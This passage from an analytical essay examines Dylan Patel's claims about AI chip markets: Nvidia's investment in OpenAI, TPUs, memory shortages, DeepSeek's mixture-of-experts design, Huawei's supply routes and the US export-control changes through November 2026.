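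### How OpenAI got its 30% saving

Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips without installing any TPUs, because it could threaten to switch. In the interview three days later, Patel said that OpenAI got 30% off because Nvidia was investing in the company. The two explanations fit together, since competition from TPUs gave Nvidia a reason to offer OpenAI something, and it offered an investment. TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on Google's TPU going external* (2025) wrongly attributes the discount to a stake that OpenAI holds in Nvidia.

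Cutting the price instead would reduce Nvidia's profit margins and alarm its investors. Patel also said that Nvidia charges Meta and the server makers Dell and Gigabyte the same price for a GPU, because special deals could get it into trouble with antitrust regulators. Nvidia couldn't easily invest in Meta, since a large stake in such a big public company would look suspicious.

But Nvidia's investment in OpenAI acts as a discount on chips only to the extent that Nvidia pays more for OpenAI's shares than another investor would. Suppose Nvidia invests $30 for every $100 of chips OpenAI buys. OpenAI needs only $70 from elsewhere, but it has also given Nvidia shares. If those shares are worth $30, OpenAI has raised money without getting its chips any cheaper.

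The claim that OpenAI had already saved the money was also premature. In February 2026 Patel and the TBPN hosts discussed Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's denial that the company had ever committed to the $100 billion investment in OpenAI that it had publicised. The role attributed to TPUs is SemiAnalysis' interpretation. Nvidia would have had a reason to invest anyway, because OpenAI needed cash to buy its chips.

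### Nvidia's position in 2026

Nvidia was still ahead in the second half of 2026. It was the only company to submit results for every new test in the 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. AMD is now trying to compete with Nvidia's racks as well as its chips. On TBPN in July 2026, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, discussed the new MI450 chip, a rack system called Helios and a $5 billion partnership with Anthropic.

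TPUs are harder to judge. Google's Gemini models show that TPUs can train and run a leading model, but Google submitted no Ironwood results to MLPerf. SemiAnalysis had hoped to add TPUs to its benchmark by the end of 2025, but its July 2026 comparison covered only Nvidia and AMD.

There may be no single best chip. Patel told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that companies get the largest gains by designing models and hardware together. Many models consist of parts called experts, only a few of which run for each token. DeepSeek designed its experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and TPUs run them poorly. Patel said OpenAI's models use a smaller share of their weights at a time than Anthropic's do, which leads the two companies towards different hardware.

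Nvidia seems to have reached a similar conclusion. It used to offer one GPU for everything, but Patel said in February that it was adding fast chips from the startup Groq and a chip called CPX for processing prompts. He took this as a sign that Nvidia didn't know where AI was going and wanted a product ready for each possibility. Google was splitting its TPUs into several types for the same reason.

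### The shortage of chips and memory

All these companies depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their most advanced chips, so more competition to Nvidia can lower prices without adding much to the total supply. Patel's February forecast of a chip shortage by 2027 is based partly on this dependence. He expected companies to add 15 to 18 gigawatts of datacenter capacity in 2026 and 30 in 2027, and thought they would find the power for it.

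Coogan had roughly estimated that AI used about 1% of the world's energy but half of the most advanced chipmaking capacity. If that is right, AI companies could at most double their share of that capacity before somebody had to build new factories, which takes years. Patel agreed that the shortages of power and chips were different. A company in a hurry can get a gas turbine through a broker for perhaps twice the normal price, but nobody can sell it a factory for advanced chips. He compared Taiwan to Arrakis, the planet in *Dune* that is the only source of a precious spice.

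Memory was also short. AI chips need a lot of it, and Patel said memory makers had built essentially no new factories since 2022 because their business swings between boom and bust. TBPN's *Open-Source AI Battle, Google Throttles Meta, Micron Margins Moon* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the memory maker Micron's profits were soaring, and Google was limiting Meta's use of Gemini because Google lacked capacity. Micron's profits support Patel's forecast. Google's lack of capacity is weaker evidence, because in November 2025 Patel and colleagues had thought power was holding Google back.

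Old chips have also gone from losing value to gaining it. In October 2025 Patel warned that cloud companies with short rental contracts could lose money as their GPUs aged. Nvidia was releasing a new generation about every 18 months with roughly 50% more performance per dollar, and Hopper rents had already fallen from $3 an hour to $2 or less. In March 2026 he explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast why an H100, a Hopper chip, was worth more than three years earlier. Either a shortage of new chips or better models that earn more revenue per chip would raise the value of old ones.

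## China's chips, DeepSeek and US export controls

### DeepSeek's design

In early 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek surprised many Americans with models that came close to the best US ones and cost far less to use. On TBPN on 6 June, Coogan asked Patel whether the US labs could learn anything from DeepSeek. Patel said OpenAI had been using one of its best-known methods, training with compact 8-bit numbers, since at least 2023. But he thought DeepSeek had gone further than the US labs in reducing how much of its model it uses at a time.

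An ordinary layer of a language model puts every token through the same large block of weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the layer has many smaller blocks, called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have a huge number of weights without needing much arithmetic per token. All the weights still have to be in memory, because the next token may be sent to different experts.

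Patel compared models by the share of experts they use. He said GPT-4 used two of its 16 experts at a time, or 1 in 8, while GPT-4o used 1 in 32 and DeepSeek 1 in 64. The OpenAI figures are his own, and OpenAI has published none. His DeepSeek figure doesn't fit DeepSeek-V3, the company's main model at the time. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) reports that V3's router picks 8 of 256 experts, or 1 in 32. If Patel was right about GPT-4o, the two models used the same share.

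The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) instead gives the share of weights used for each token, which is 37 billion out of 671 billion, or about 1 in 18. This is more than 1 in 32 because some parts of the model, including a shared expert, process every token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all its weights for every token, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses, yet DeepSeek-V3 beat it on most of the report's benchmarks.

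DeepSeek also made its experts smaller and more numerous. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that splitting each expert into several pieces and having the router choose proportionally more of them keeps the amount of arithmetic the same but allows far more combinations. There are 120 ways to choose 2 experts out of 16, but if each is split into four, there are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 out of 64.

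Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours and cost about $5.5 million, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). That is about $2 per GPU hour, roughly what it cost to rent the chips. The $5.5 million doesn't include staff or earlier experiments, so DeepSeek spent much more than that to develop the model.

Patel thought other companies could learn most from what DeepSeek had published about reinforcement learning and efficient inference. The leading US labs had already found many of the same savings, he said, but had kept some of the money as profit instead of cutting prices.

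### Why DeepSeek was slow

DeepSeek's low prices also came from slow service. Patel said it gave each user about 20 tokens a second, compared with 100 to 200 at OpenAI and other US labs. DeepSeek was short of chips, so it served users in large batches.

He complained that he could read faster than DeepSeek wrote. That is unlikely, since 20 tokens a second is about 900 English words a minute. But that speed is a problem when a model reasons at length before it answers. The user waits nearly seven minutes for 8,000 tokens of reasoning at 20 tokens a second, compared with 80 seconds at 100.

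*Reasoning Beyond Limits* puts DeepSeek-V3's speed at 60 tokens a second, three times Patel's figure. Both figures could be right, because speed depends on batch size.

Patel said many people in China got around the problem by using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, even though they weren't supposed to. Under government pressure, Chinese cloud companies such as Baidu and Tencent also offered DeepSeek's models, but he thought China still had no good chatbot for ordinary users. On his account, the chip shortage limited how well DeepSeek could serve a strong model to users, even though the company had been able to train one.

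### Subsidies for everyone, or deals with a few

Patel argued in June that Chinese industrial policy is sometimes more capitalistic than American policy. Under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 US law that subsidises chip factories, the government negotiates with one company at a time over a particular plant. He said China often offers everyone the same terms: a set payment for a given output, cheap land, or ten years without tax for a company that builds a factory for older, 28-nanometre chips.

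Patel's example was China's national railway company, which invests its railway profits in factories that make power chips, which control electric current in trains and other machines. Its profits from the factories are then tax-free. He said the company had become the largest power-chip maker in China and one of the ten largest in the world, and he expected it to reach the top five within a few years.

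With general terms, officials don't have to guess which company will succeed, and companies from outside the industry may join, as the railway example shows. General terms can also lead to spending on chips that nobody needs. Patel overstated the contrast, because the CHIPS Act also created a 25% tax credit for companies that build chip factories in the US, and the Chinese government's chip fund invests in companies it selects.

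Patel thought China was even further ahead in robots. He said it now made more of them than Germany, South Korea, Japan and the US combined, and that American motors and other parts could cost ten times as much as Chinese ones. He expected cheap machines with wheels and simple grippers to be useful before humanoid robots, and said China would make all of them.

### Huawei's chips and their foreign parts

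On TBPN, Patel said little about export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. In the June interview, he discussed DeepSeek's chip shortage but not the rules. He said much more about them that month in a conference talk, *The Geopolitics of AI Infrastructure*.

The talk began with Huawei, whose Ascend chips are weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei makes up for this by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's GB200 rack. If both systems' links worked equally well, each Huawei chip would need about 19% of an Nvidia chip's performance for CloudMatrix to match the GB200 rack.

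The links are harder to build, however. Nvidia's 72 GPUs are close enough together for copper cables. Huawei's chips fill 12 racks, and its network switches fill another four, according to the conference's write-up of the talk (2025). Huawei therefore has to use optical cables. Patel said Nvidia had tried to link 256 H100s optically in a system called Ranger, but it was too expensive, unreliable and power-hungry to produce. He admired Huawei for building such a system, but admitted there was no data on its reliability. The extra power mattered less in China, which he said had added the equivalent of the US grid in seven years.

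Much of the hardware came from abroad. Patel estimated that Huawei had 2.9 million chips' worth of silicon from TSMC. According to the write-up, the correct figure is 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Huawei's 910C uses two dies, so that would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. Patel alleged that the silicon came through Sophgo, a cryptocurrency-mining company that hid its connection to Huawei. TSMC had supposedly stopped supplying it by the time of the talk.

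The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes in stacks that sit beside the die. The US restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. According to Patel, Samsung sold the memory to a Taiwanese company, CoAsia, which passed it to another, Faraday. Faraday attached it to a chip that did nothing and shipped the package to China, where somebody removed the memory and put it on an Ascend chip. Patel said this was completely legal and that Huawei had stockpiled about 13 million stacks, but the write-up treats both claims as unproven.

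To replace the dies from TSMC, Huawei would need SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Patel said SMIC had enough tools to process 50,000 wafers, or discs of silicon, a month, but that the only advanced SMIC chip anyone had found was for phones. Phone chips are easier to make because they are small. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. As an illustration, with 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82% of dies of one square centimetre would work, but only 30% of dies of six square centimetres. Patel expected SMIC to make AI chips in very high volume during 2025, and eventually millions of them.

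SMIC still depended entirely on foreign tools. Patel said the company ran wafers through imported and Chinese machines side by side and used the results to improve the Chinese ones. It also took imported machines apart to copy them. So selling a tool to SMIC also helps Chinese toolmakers learn to replace it.

### What the H20 restriction cost

In April 2025 the US began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker GPU that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Patel estimated that this kept about a million GPUs out of China. He called the sanctions "completely useless" because there were ways around them, but his estimate suggests that they deprived China of a lot of computing power.

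Patel put Nvidia's loss on unsold stock at $5 billion. Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge, which also covered commitments to buy parts. He also said Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had told investors that the company would have sold $50 billion of GPUs to China that year without the restrictions. According to the write-up, she was describing the future size of the whole Chinese market, not sales Nvidia was sure to make.

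### Chips for the Gulf

In the same talk, Patel described President Trump's 2025 deals with the Gulf states. Under the deal with the United Arab Emirates, he said, the local company G42 could buy 500,000 GPUs a year, about enough for a gigawatt datacenter. G42 could keep a fifth of them, and the rest would go to US companies operating there. The Emirates would also invest a dollar in the US for every dollar it spent on AI infrastructure at home.

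Patel objected that somebody could smuggle the chips to China, or Chinese companies could rent them without moving them, and he doubted that US officials could prevent either. He also said the deals would give more power to authoritarian monarchies. He still supported the deals because the US was short of electricity and Gulf investors would pay for datacenters that OpenAI could rent. He expected OpenAI to have more computing power in 2027 or 2028 as a result.

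He had said on TBPN that he didn't expect any country except the US and China to succeed with its own AI models, because people would use the best foreign ones. But he said a country that buys GPUs can rent them out and recover some of the cost, whereas a mediocre model is worth almost nothing.

### Tools, chips or access to models

Coogan raised export controls directly in February 2026, soon after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons. Coogan contrasted this with the view of the technology writer Ben Thompson, who would sell China chips to keep it dependent on Nvidia's software, but would not sell it the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Coogan wondered about a third policy of selling neither and letting Chinese customers pay to use American models over the internet.

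Patel told TBPN that he was closer to Thompson, though he didn't entirely agree with him. He argued, mainly on economic grounds, that tens of billions of dollars of tools would let China make hundreds of billions of dollars of chips or AI services. American companies would keep more of that value if the US sold China the chips instead, and still more if it sold access to models.

He also worried that China, if cornered, might respond with military action or by taking control of more global supply chains. He said China would have less reason to leave Taiwan as it is if it couldn't have Taiwan's chips. But he didn't want China to own a technology that could transform its economy and its armed forces.

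The economic argument is weaker if China refuses to become dependent, as Patel said it might. His examples were that Chinese users had pirated Windows and that China had done without Visa until it had its own payment systems, which he considered better. Anthropic did not sell access to its models in China, but he said traffic data showed Chinese users reaching them through South Korea and other countries.

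### The case for strict controls and Nvidia's case for selling

Supporters of strict controls cite national security, and many also want to keep computing power from Chinese labs so that the US stays ahead in AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, said in a 2026 statement that it wants to ensure that sensitive technologies are "not exploited in ways that threaten U.S. national security".

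Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). When he lobbied Trump, he said that American companies competing abroad would help push back against Chinese rivals, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

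The disagreement is largely about how soon Chinese chipmakers can replace Nvidia. If they can do it quickly, the controls mostly provide Huawei with customers and the money to improve. If they need many years, each Nvidia chip sold gives Chinese labs computing power they couldn't otherwise get.

Huang's argument also depends on China wanting the chips, which the US tested in January 2026. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it began reviewing applications to sell China the H200 case by case instead of presuming denial. The H200 is a much better chip than the H20. Sellers had to show that there were enough chips for US customers and have the exports tested in the US. Trump also imposed a 25% duty on the chips, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*.

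Few chips reached China. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had US permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited by Technopolis News, says Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than rely on better ones from Nvidia. This considerably weakens Huang's argument, because Nvidia can't keep China dependent on chips that Beijing won't let in.

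Kress, by then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said on 17 November that the company would stop selling H200s in China. Huang had stepped down the week before.

### The rules since November 2026

The US changed the rules again that week, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. Companies such as Megaspeed had filled datacenters in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. The older controls did not cover this arrangement because the chips never entered China.

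Under the new rule, in force since 19 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a datacenter, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked datacenters count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting up a cluster.

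Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except for qualifying US companies there. Datacenters that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also tightens the checks that manufacturers such as TSMC must make on chip designers, which is relevant to the Sophgo route Patel described. It formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from January 2025 to license chip exports worldwide.

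Guidance in May had already confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences to receive the chips, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). The November rule also covers chips that a Chinese company rents from another owner.

Renting seems to have been important. Technopolis News reported that all the leading Chinese models showed signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars Nvidia from selling to China. An export lawyer it cites thinks the training may have happened in datacenters abroad. The investment bank Jefferies expects the new rule to reduce Nvidia's datacenter revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, though Kress said demand from other customers would make up for the loss.

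It is less clear how strictly officials will enforce the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, although the Commerce Department would normally do so. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this showed Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". Kessler had also been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

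### How many chips China makes

Chinese chipmakers have taken over much of their home market. Huawei's Eric Xu said the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* that analysts expect Chinese companies to reach that share. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two rivals should gain the most.

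These figures don't show that China has enough chips, because a company can have a large share of a market that its strongest competitor has almost left. In September Huawei said it would release the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, nine months early, but admitted that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The 960 is due to go on sale in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).
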